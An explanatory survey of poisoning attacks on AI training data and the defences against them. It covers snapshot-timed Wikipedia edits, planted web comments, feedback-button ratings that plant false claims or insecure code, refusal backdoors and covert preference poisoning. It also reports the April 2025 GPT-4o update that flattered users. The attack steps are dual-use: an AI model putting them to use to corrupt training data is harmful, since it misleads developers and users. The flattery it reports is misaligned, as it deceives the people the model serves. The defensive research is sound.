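Developers often discover late that an account can't be trusted, for example when the owner of a stolen account complains. Recalculating the trust score then keeps out the account's next messages, but its earlier ones have already trained the model. To remove those, the developer has to know which training messages came from that account. Meta removed identifying details from its conversations before training on them. Giving each contributor a random code would let a developer do the same and still trace an account's messages, as long as the code stays attached to the data after the training run.

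## Wikipedia snapshots: waiting before data is included

If a developer waits before including data, it may find out that an account was stolen before training on the account's messages. The best measurements of how long it takes people to discover bad data come from Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Unlike field data, Wikipedia articles are not a by-product of people using an AI system, and volunteer editors check them. But like field data, Wikipedia takes contributions from almost anyone, and developers collect them at known times.

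### An edit timed to the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live site. Instead, developers train on snapshots of the whole text, published by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model from Google.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit the snapshots. Editors remove most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when Wikimedia's software will copy an article can change it just before. Even if an editor reverts the change half an hour later, the snapshot keeps the bad version, and developers train models on it.

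At the time of the study, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the job took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the pace hardly changed between snapshots. An attacker could therefore predict when the software would reach an article:

copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

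If the software copied an article 9 hours and 20 minutes into the last snapshot, it would probably copy it at about the same point in the next one.

Wikimedia publishes the time of every edit, but not the time at which it copied each article. Each article must have been copied between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first edit left out. Because each program copies articles in order, the ranges for neighbouring articles narrow the estimate. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time.

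The researchers used Wikipedia's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to estimate how long bad edits last, and made no edits themselves. They identified reversions by the wording of editors' comments. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, so the real times may be longer.

They estimated that a well-timed edit would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. The estimate is cautious because they counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest, and they allowed only one attempt per article. But Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' internet addresses, so no attacker could poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. A smaller attack is more plausible. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would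 have to make about 3,850 edits to plant the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor.

Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 had a higher rate than the English one, which made them easier to attack. Rates across the 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the copying times more accurately.

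Wikimedia dropped its mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and began publishing a new kind of export, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, its public task tracker. Staff described the new files as more stable and did not mention poisoning. They also said they had no plan to remove the old system's file of current articles, so the timing attack may still work on that file, though with one opportunity a month instead of two.

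### Random order or a holding period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. In the first, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. Using an average of 2.5 hours for editors to detect vandalism, they calculated that the random order would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or 89.5%, of articles.

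This looks slightly too high beside their other figures, which imply that about 10% of reversions take more than a day. Random order cannot keep those edits out, because they are still there whenever the software reaches the page. Another 22% take between an hour and a day. If those edits last six hours on average, the software will copy a quarter of them, and the protected share falls to about 84%. This is still better than the present order, under which an attacker who edits an hour ahead could expect about 32% of bad edits to survive. The 6.5% estimate is not comparable because it rests on much more cautious assumptions about timing.

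Under the second remedy, delayed inclusion, Wikimedia would copy the articles, hold the copy for a set period, apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time, and then release it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that lengthening this period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

The corrections are essential because if Wikimedia released the same copy a day later, the vandalism would still be in it. Similarly, a developer who quarantines user reports has to check them again before training, against the list of accounts closed since the reports arrived. The corrections also have to come from trusted people, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text.

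The 90% covers only edits that somebody eventually reverted. Edits that nobody noticed don't appear in the reversion data, so the share of all malicious edits that a day's wait would stop must be lower. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose quiet articles, or languages with few moderators. Attackers could also make small changes that look correct to a human reader but affect a model.

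### How long to wait

Take an invented service that discovers half of all attacks within seven days, and half of the remaining ones in each week after that. It retrains weekly, and the attackers send their poison just before each collection closes. A hold of T days then stops a share of attacks equal to

1 − 0.5^(T/7)

The table also shows what happens if nobody is looking for 30% of the attacks, for instance because they use a trigger that no test includes.

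| Hold | Attacks stopped if people look for all of them | Attacks stopped if nobody looks for 30% | Age of the model's newest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 to 7 days |
| 7 days | 50% | 35% | 7 to 14 days |
| 14 days | 75% | 52.5% | 14 to 21 days |
| 21 days | 87.5% | 61% | 21 to 28 days |
| 42 days | 98.4% | 69% | 42 to 49 days |

Each extra week of waiting stops half as many additional attacks as the week before, but makes the model's data a week older. No matter how long the service waits, it stops at most 70% of the attacks unless someone looks for the rest. The service would gain more by starting to look for them than by doubling a 21-day hold.

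The example probably overstates the benefit of long holds, because discovery slows down over time. On Wikipedia, editors make half of their reversions within five minutes. If they kept reverting half of the remaining bad edits every five minutes, only one in 4,096 would last an hour, but about a third do. Editors find obvious vandalism quickly, and the rest can stay up for a long time. A developer who measures discoveries in the first week and assumes the same rate afterwards will therefore overestimate how many bad edits editors will find in the second and third weeks.

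A hold also works better if the service can trace one bad report to the other accounts in the campaign, because it can then delete everything they sent. If it has to find each report separately, an attacker who sends 2,000 reports will still have 250 left after a 21-day hold, which may be enough for a backdoor.

Waiting makes the model more out of date. With weekly retraining, the newest data is 3.5 days old on average, and a 21-day hold raises that to 24.5 days. A mail filter would then learn about a ten-day spam campaign only after it was over. The service could block the senders in the meantime, but false reports would then take effect immediately. Even a one-day hold is impractical for a product like the coding assistant Cursor, which retrains on user behaviour every few hours.

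### Measuring an attack by its dates

An attacker with enough accounts can send any amount of poison despite a contributor cap. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, put no limit on the amount and measure an attack by two lengths of time:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the first poisoned item + 1

duration = date of the last poisoned item − date of the first + 1

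If collection ends in December and the attacker was active in September and October, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. A model is temporally robust on a given input if no attack below a certain earliness or duration can change its answer, however many items the attacker inserts or removes.

Waiting before including data works only if attackers cannot backdate what they send, even if they can choose when to send it. Developers should therefore date each record by when the server received it, because users control the clocks on their phones and sensors.

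In a defence called temporal aggregation, the developer trains a small model each month on the latest n months of data and keeps the earlier models. The newest k models then vote on every input. If n is 1 and k is 24, an attack that began three months ago can affect at most three of the 24 votes.

Suppose 20 of the 24 models classify a headline as politics and four older ones classify it as world news. In the worst case, an attack that began seven months ago switches seven votes, and politics still wins by 13 to 11. An attack that began eight months ago could tie the vote. Even if all 24 models agreed, an attacker who had been active for more than 12 months could control the majority, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond 12 months.

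An attack of a given duration can affect more models if their training periods overlap. Each month's data is used to train n models, so an attack lasting d months can affect d + n − 1 of them. With n = 12, one month of poisoning affects 12 models, or half the votes.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017. The models sorted headlines into 41 categories and were tested on the last 35 months, using only earlier data for training. With n = 1 and k = 24, the guarantee held for what they call a sizable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They didn't carry out any attacks, since the guarantee follows from counting the votes. The loss of accuracy was small, but even the best accuracy, from training on the latest month alone, was only 54.1%.

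The scheme requires little extra computation, because the developer still trains one model per month and the models can share most of their layers at prediction time, as they did in this experiment. The scheme would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because 24 models cannot easily vote on long text answers.

The guarantee is also of little use against an attacker who never stops, since a spammer who has sent false reports for two years has influenced all 24 models. But the scheme can force an attacker to keep going for longer. If a backdoor needed 250 examples in each monthly model, an attacker would have to place about 3,000 over a year to control half the votes, and the developer would have that year to notice. Wang and Feizi similarly argue that a longer attack would give filters more data to work with.

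Their results also roughly show how the effect of older data on accuracy varies by subject. When they trained on the latest 12 months of data instead of only the latest month, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news and from 62.1% to 54.0% on politics. On travel it rose from 52.3% to 62.3%, because those headlines changed less and the model had more of them to learn from. This did not test a holding period, since every training set still included the latest month. Accuracy on world news may also have fallen partly because HuffPost used different categories in different years. Still, a developer could reasonably hold data on slow-changing subjects for longer than data on the news.

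### Poison in web comments

Wikipedia is a small part of the web text that developers collect, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could poison training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites. Such an attacker doesn't know when, or whether, a crawler will visit a page, and so has to post widely.

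The team didn't post on real websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and put the pages through the processing that produced Dolma 3. They estimated the chance of success in three steps:

- 3.4% of 181,857 pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text from the page.
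- 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters, which check for things like length and repetition, English text, and general quality.

Multiplying these gives 0.13%. The filters did not single out the poison very strongly, since only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed. To get 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

That number overstates the difficulty of the attack, because the attacker can skip pages without comments. A comment on a page that the crawler visits has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments. The estimate leaves out obstacles such as protection against automated posting and moderators who delete comments before the crawler arrives. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account.

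To measure the effect, the team trained language models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A neutral model would do so about 50% of the time.

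| Share of poisoned tokens | 1.3-billion-parameter model | Same model after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, used only clean data and removed most of the bias. The remaining bias was two or three percentage points, which could be chance, since the test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies. More bias remained in the smallest model, which scored 7.4 points above its clean version at the highest dose. When the team removed the question-and-answer labels that make the poison easier to filter out, no bias remained in the largest model after tuning.

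The attack also needs far more than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At a 4% success rate, an attacker would have to post around 250,000 comments to get that many in. The study shows that comments can get through the filters, but it is weaker evidence that they would noticeably change a finished assistant.

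### Comparing two copies of the same page

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences. In one, a developer compares copies of the same page from successive crawls and treats the page as riskier if new user comments have appeared. They did not test this one. It would probably flag many of the pages where people are having a real conversation, because active discussions gain comments all the time.

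A stricter version would include only text that appears in two successive snapshots. To poison Wikipedia data, an attacker would then need a bad edit to stay in place for a month, or would have to time two edits correctly. If each edit had a 6.5% chance of success and the two were independent, the combined chance would be 0.4%. In practice it would be higher, because an article that nobody watches one month is probably unwatched the next. Every new passage would also have to wait a month, whether or not it is poisoned. The comparison would not catch a planted comment on an abandoned blog, where no one deletes anything.

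Many image datasets contain only links and captions, so each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could buy expired web domains and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Controlling 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images this way would have cost $60. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

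The proposed defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a code that changes if the file changes at all, and to discard any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched. A developer using the hashes would lose 62% of the available images, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them.

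When Carlini and colleagues compared what the images showed instead of the exact files, they still found that 175 million of the dataset's 400 million images had changed within about five months. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found no sign of an attack. A developer can avoid these false alarms by saving a copy of the data when it first arrives and training on that copy, if storage costs and privacy rules allow.

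User reports are easier to handle because a report doesn't change after someone sends it, though related information can. Before releasing a report from quarantine, a mail service could check whether the reporting account is still open, whether its owner has complained of a break-in, and whether the service still gives the same verdict on the message.

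## Chat assistants: poisoning through feedback buttons, and what content filters catch

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply can teach the chatbot what to write, much as a "not spam" click teaches a mail filter how to sort messages. The companies that run the large assistants collect these ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who rates a reply allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, so the ratings it uses come largely from consumer accounts, which almost anyone can open.

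Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement. The company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train its models on them. Before using the feedback, it removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it prevents per-user caps and trust weighting after that point unless a random code replaces the ID. Anthropic does not say whether it uses such a code.

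### How a rating changes the model

Preference tuning is the training of a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Meta did this for BlenderBot 3x through a reward model, but other methods use the ratings directly. Two common ones, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), both start from how much training has changed the probability of a reply y to a prompt x:

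r(x, y) = log(new probability of y / old probability of y)

If training doubles the probability of a reply, r is 0.69. If it halves the probability, r is −0.69.

KTO needs only a single rating for each reply, which is what a thumbs button supplies. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

KTO loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The term z is the average of r over the replies the new model would give to that prompt. With β at 1 and z at 0, doubling the probability of a reply that a user liked cuts the loss from 0.50 to 0.33. Doubling the probability of a disliked reply raises it to 0.67.

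DPO needs two replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (r of the preferred reply − r of the rejected reply))

This loss depends only on how much the probabilities of the two replies have changed relative to each other. If the preferred reply's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while the rejected reply's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.10 (with β at 1). Even then, the model gives the preferred reply only once in 500 attempts.

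Both methods take the user's verdict as the truth, but it can be wrong even without an attacker. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters work on simulated tasks by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In one version, the judge was a second model that read only the customer's request and reaction. On one customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

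In a shopping test, where users did know the outcome, the share of failures among accepted attempts was a good predictor of a model's performance after 14 days, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. The models were tiny and the users simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large assistant. But a person who asks a chatbot for a fact is often in the customers' position, because they don't already know the answer.

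### Poisoning with prompts and ratings alone

An outsider at a chat window controls less than an attacker who can write training examples, because the model writes the reply. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked whether an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers could still plant a false claim. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes produces the false claim and sometimes an accurate reply, then gives the false claim a thumbs-up and the accurate reply a thumbs-down. The company later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

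The claim has to appear on some attempts so that there is something to reward, but not on all of them, because the ratings would then have little left to change. When the group tried to lead models this way, the two 7-billion-parameter models they used, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B, produced the wanted reply 68% and 47% of the time. GPT-5, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, did so 43% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5 on such ratings, so only the first half of the attack, getting the model to produce the reply, has been shown to work on it.

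In the main experiments, the group tuned Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. They then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added to each request the question that later users would ask.

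To estimate the attack's maximum effect, the group also put the false replies directly into the training data, as an insider could. The model then chose the false statement 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Going through the feedback button therefore makes the attack considerably less effective, but it still works.

The 51% is close to the 50% that a model would score by guessing between two options, so the basic attack seems to have removed the model's confidence that the animal does not exist without convincing it that the animal does. The 65% is somewhat above chance.

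### Dilution with honest ratings

The group then varied the amount of honest data, using false but plausible financial headlines instead of the invented animal. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time. With only 100, the effect was still statistically significant. When the group mixed poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones at a ratio of one to a hundred, the rate was 73%.

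Before any poisoning, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time, because small models often guess about financial news. Poisoning therefore raised that rate by 39 percentage points in the diluted test, a large effect for 1% of the data. Much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Their explanation is that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push in unrelated directions and don't cancel them.

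The model's general ability barely changed. On a short version of a standard knowledge test, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the insider version of the attack, and stayed at around 60% after the version that used only ratings.

### Free answers, and a second training method

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When the group asked open questions instead, the results were much weaker, except for code.

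| What the model had to do | Training method | Poisoned examples | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a statement about an invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% |
| Choose between a true and a false headline | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% |
| Choose between secure and insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Write code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Answer freely about the animal or the news | KTO | up to 2,000 of 5,000 | mostly unchanged |
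| Answer freely, in a preliminary test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Choose a statement about the animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Answer freely about the animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

The insecure code skipped a check that confirms the identity of the server a program connects to. Programmers often skip this check, so the model had probably learned the habit already and poisoning only had to make it more likely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it has already learned than to make it contradict what it has learned. Their results fit this explanation, though they tested only one kind of insecure code. For false facts, half of a 10,000-example dataset had to be poisoned before 16% of the free answers repeated them, and an outsider is unlikely to supply half of a large company's ratings. The group expects that enough poison would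 eventually override the model's earlier learning, but this is an extrapolation.

The paper describes the effect under DPO as comparable to that under KTO, which is generous. The wording does not make clear whether the 11% is the model's new rate of false choices or the increase over the original 5%, but either way it is far below 51%.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result. The attacker could write the preferred replies directly, and poisoned 10% of the pairs to make the model speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO, the attack worked on 30% of test prompts for the Pythia model and 7% for Qwen. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote. The paper suggests this may be because DPO rewards making a reply more likely relative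 to the alternative, as in the example above where a reply doubled in probability but stayed rare.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need a large poisoned set to mislead preference tuning on data collected in advance. It also describes defences against deliberate attacks in that setting as a gap in the literature.

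Hillel and colleagues did not test a commercial system. A company might train a reward model on the ratings first, mix them with paid annotators' judgements, or discard most of them. Any of these could weaken or stop the attack. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can change more than a model's tone, but weak evidence that someone could make a leading chatbot repeat an invented fact. It gives developers reason to protect coding assistants in particular.

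### How the six gates would fare

The experiment did not check the ratings before training on them, so the points below are inferred from how the attack works, and nobody has measured them.

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute looks like the cheapest safeguard. The paper presents the attack as one that a single user can carry out, but with a cap of three ratings per account in each training set, 200 ratings would take 67 accounts. As with mail reports, that many accounts may cost little, but the attacker would still have to run them without being noticed, which many pranksters would not do.

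Trust weighting would help against new accounts, but less against an attacker with a history of sensible ratings. Anthropic has a rule against combining feedback with a user's other conversations, and if other companies follow it, that history is limited to the ratings. A developer could also check each rating against a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgements. If a user gave a thumbs-up to a plainly false statement, the model would probably score the statement low. But it might well give a high score to code that runs correctly and skips a security check, the case where the attack worked best.

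An anomaly filter can look for rated replies that repeat the user's own words. The model would not produce an invented fact unprompted, so the attacker's request has to contain it in some form, and the reply then repeats it. A developer could drop such ratings or give them less weight in training, but this would also affect ratings from people who ask a chatbot to correct or shorten their writing, since those replies repeat the user's words as well. Comparing the whole batch with the previous month's might work better, because 200 rated conversations about an animal nobody had mentioned before would stand out, though ratings about a well-known stock index would not.

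Delayed inclusion would do little. Readers notice vandalism on Wikipedia, but the attacker's conversations are private and harm nobody until the company has retrained. Waiting would help if the company closed the account for another reason in the meantime, or if later events disproved the claim, as with a headline about a market crash that didn't happen.

Holdout replay with a general test would miss the attack, judging by the steady scores on the knowledge test. A developer who tested for the planted behaviour would catch it easily. It makes sense to test for insecure code, and if 60% of a candidate's programs leave out a security check, an automatic code scanner would show it after a few dozen samples, but no tester would think to ask about an animal that someone has just invented.

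A related experiment gives some measurements of holdout replay, though for a system that learns differently. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant whose parameters never change. Instead, an optimiser edits a file of instructions for the assistant, and keeps an edited version only if it scores higher on a validation set. The attacker poisoned some of the reference answers that the optimiser learns from, so that it would write a rule giving a fixed wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared.

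With 100 training questions, 10 of them poisoned, the optimiser wrote the rule several times, but a clean validation set kept it out of the final instructions. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation answers were also poisoned, the rule reached the final instructions. Each of these settings was run only once. In three larger runs, with 400 training questions and 30% of them poisoned, the rule passed a clean validation set every time. The final instructions produced the attacker's answer on all 200 test questions with the trigger and on none of the 200 without it.

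A rule like this can pass clean tests because it does no harm on clean questions. If the same round of edits contains a real improvement, the score rises and the update can pass with the rule in it. Koh and colleagues call this a carrier effect. Poisoned feedback ratings could plausibly get through the same way, since a retrained chatbot usually gets better at something and the developer sees one score for the whole update.

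Whether human reviewers catch poisoned ratings depends on which ratings they read. If they read 20 chosen at random from the experiment's 2,000, they would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 200 poisoned ones, and they would probably notice the odd request. If 100 ratings in a million were poisoned, reading 300 at random would give them only a 3% chance of seeing one. Reviewing the ratings grouped by account or subject would be far more efficient, but again the developer needs to have kept the account codes.

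Of the six, a cap and a comparison of batches by subject seem the most promising, and neither requires judging whether any one reply is true. They would make the attack considerably harder, but an attacker with a hundred accounts and a common subject could still get past both.

### Removing the examples that surprise the model

Many developers would rather have a filter that scans the data and removes whatever looks wrong. A simple filter can use the loss on each training example, which in ordinary fine-tuning is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Wan and colleagues earlier proposed dropping high-loss examples, on the theory that a model learns ordinary tasks faster than it learns poison.

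Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested loss filtering against an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of a political party. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated only 48 of the poisoned examples, along with about 4,950 good ones. Removing half the data at random would have eliminated about 50 poisoned examples.

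The researchers' explanation is that safety training had already taught the model how to refuse, so poisoned examples that extended refusal to a new context were predictable to it. This seems likely to apply to poisoned ratings too, because the replies an attacker rates come from the model itself and should be quite predictable to it given the request. However, nobody has tested this, and the poison here consisted of written refusals, not ratings.

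This attack can work even if only a small part of the poison remains in the data. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68% of requests about the targeted group. When the attack targeted only one party's health policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data produced a 73% refusal rate. The models refused only about 2% of requests on other subjects, so they would have looked normal in a general test.

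Inspecting the finished model did not work either. The researchers tested a published detector that looks for signs of poisoning in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that stores the result of fine-tuning. It classed all ten of their poisoned adapters as harmless, even after they added other adapters poisoned the same way to its training examples. It easily recognised adapters poisoned by older methods.

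### Poison that reads like ordinary answers

A loss filter ignores the meaning of the text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a dataset on which a language model does no better, even when it reads every example and is told what to look for. The dataset consists of short answers to everyday instructions, none of which mentions the subject that the attacker wants to promote. Models trained on these answers still come to favour that subject.

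The group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on datasets meant to promote Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named it.

| Subject promoted | Poison an informed filter caught | Named after deleting a random 10% of the data | Named after the informed filter | Named after another model reworded every answer |
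|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter was a language model that had received a full description of the attack, including its target. No filter in this comparison caught more than 6% of the poison. A less informed version of the same filter flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. The filters rely on visible signs in the text, and this attack left almost none. They caught every example of a conventional backdoor that used an odd trigger word.

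The paper reports that the attack survived eleven defences, but that count appears to include random deletion, which is only a baseline. "Survived" here means that no defence reliably stopped the attack, though some weakened it. Rewording cut the rate for Stalin to 8%. A classifier trained on examples of the poison cut that rate to 0% in a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, but left the rates for the other three targets between 34% and 56%. A real developer would not have such examples to train on.

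The study is less alarming for field data because its datasets were entirely poisoned unless the paper states otherwise. In tests with mixed data, the effect also depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Hillel and colleagues found the opposite with poisoned ratings. In this study, honest data does dilute the attack, so limiting how much any one source can supply should work well against it.

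The attacker also has to write the answers, which people pressing a feedback button cannot do. A purchased dataset or a partner's chat logs would be a more natural route. Draganov and colleagues did not test preference tuning. They also did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoning, although they thought the examples looked harmless.

Auditors detected the attack better by questioning the finished models directly about their preferences than by reading the data. A language model that judged the answers found something odd in every test of the ordinary attack and in 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. In that version, mentioning Reagan in the prompt made models favour Catholicism, and half of the 50,000 training examples were poisoned.

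### Looking for what the poison has in common

The poisoned examples in an attack have to push the model in the same direction, so they may share something that a filter can find across a whole dataset, even if each one looks fine on its own. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to filter paired images and text.

The filter first converts every image and text into a list of numbers, using existing models that it does not retrain. It then computes six measures for each example. Some check whether pictures similar to this one come with similar text. Others count how often a phrase occurs in the whole dataset, or test whether deleting the phrase makes the text fit the picture better. If an attacker attaches the same phrase to many unrelated pictures, several of these measures should be unusual at once.

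TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and counts, for each example, how many rankings place it in their top 10%. It then orders the examples from most to least suspicious and has to decide where to cut. For each possible fraction p, it computes

p × (contrast − 2)

where the contrast is the average count among the top fraction p minus the average among the rest. Suppose the top 5% has a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% has a contrast of 2.5. The scores are 0.075 and 0.05, so the filter cuts at 5%. In a last step, it looks for an uncommon phrase that many of the suspicious examples share, and can switch to removing every example that contains the phrase.

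Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data. The filter with the next-highest catch rate removed 46.9% of the poisoned data and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack worked at most 1% of the time on the model trained on the filtered data.

A high catch rate did not always help. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison in a separate test lowered the success rate to 1.55%, so the remaining 8.7% was enough to keep the attack working.

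Li and colleagues then let the attacker know exactly how the filter works. Rewording the text left two attacks as easy to detect as before. In a third, using two alternative phrasings reduced the catch rate to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. In a fourth, changing both pictures and text cut the catch rate to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. This partly supports the idea that poison has to leave a common trace to work, since hiding the trace made the attack much less effective.

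The filter is less suited to regular retraining. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5%, and an outsider would normally contribute far less than 5% of a large service's data. The filter also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% of a clean dataset from mixed sources. Field data comes from many sources, so a developer who ran this filter before every weekly update might lose up to a fifth of the honest data each week, whether or not anyone was attacking.

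## GPT-4o, April 2025: human review of a feedback-trained update

Honest ratings can also push a chatbot in a direction its developer does not want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The ratings were users' real opinions, not the work of an attacker. The update did well on the company's formal tests, and the only people who noticed a problem before the launch could not stop it.

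### Release and rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in each conversation, to reduce these effects quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

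Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They reported that the late-March version that OpenAI restored had also been too flattering, and that the company chose it to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback helps only if the older model is sound, and after several updates in the same direction it may not be.

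### A reward signal from the thumbs buttons

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

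OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. To show how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If ratings make up 10% of the total score, the frank reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.73 to 0.68, even though the scores from each signal are the same as before. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

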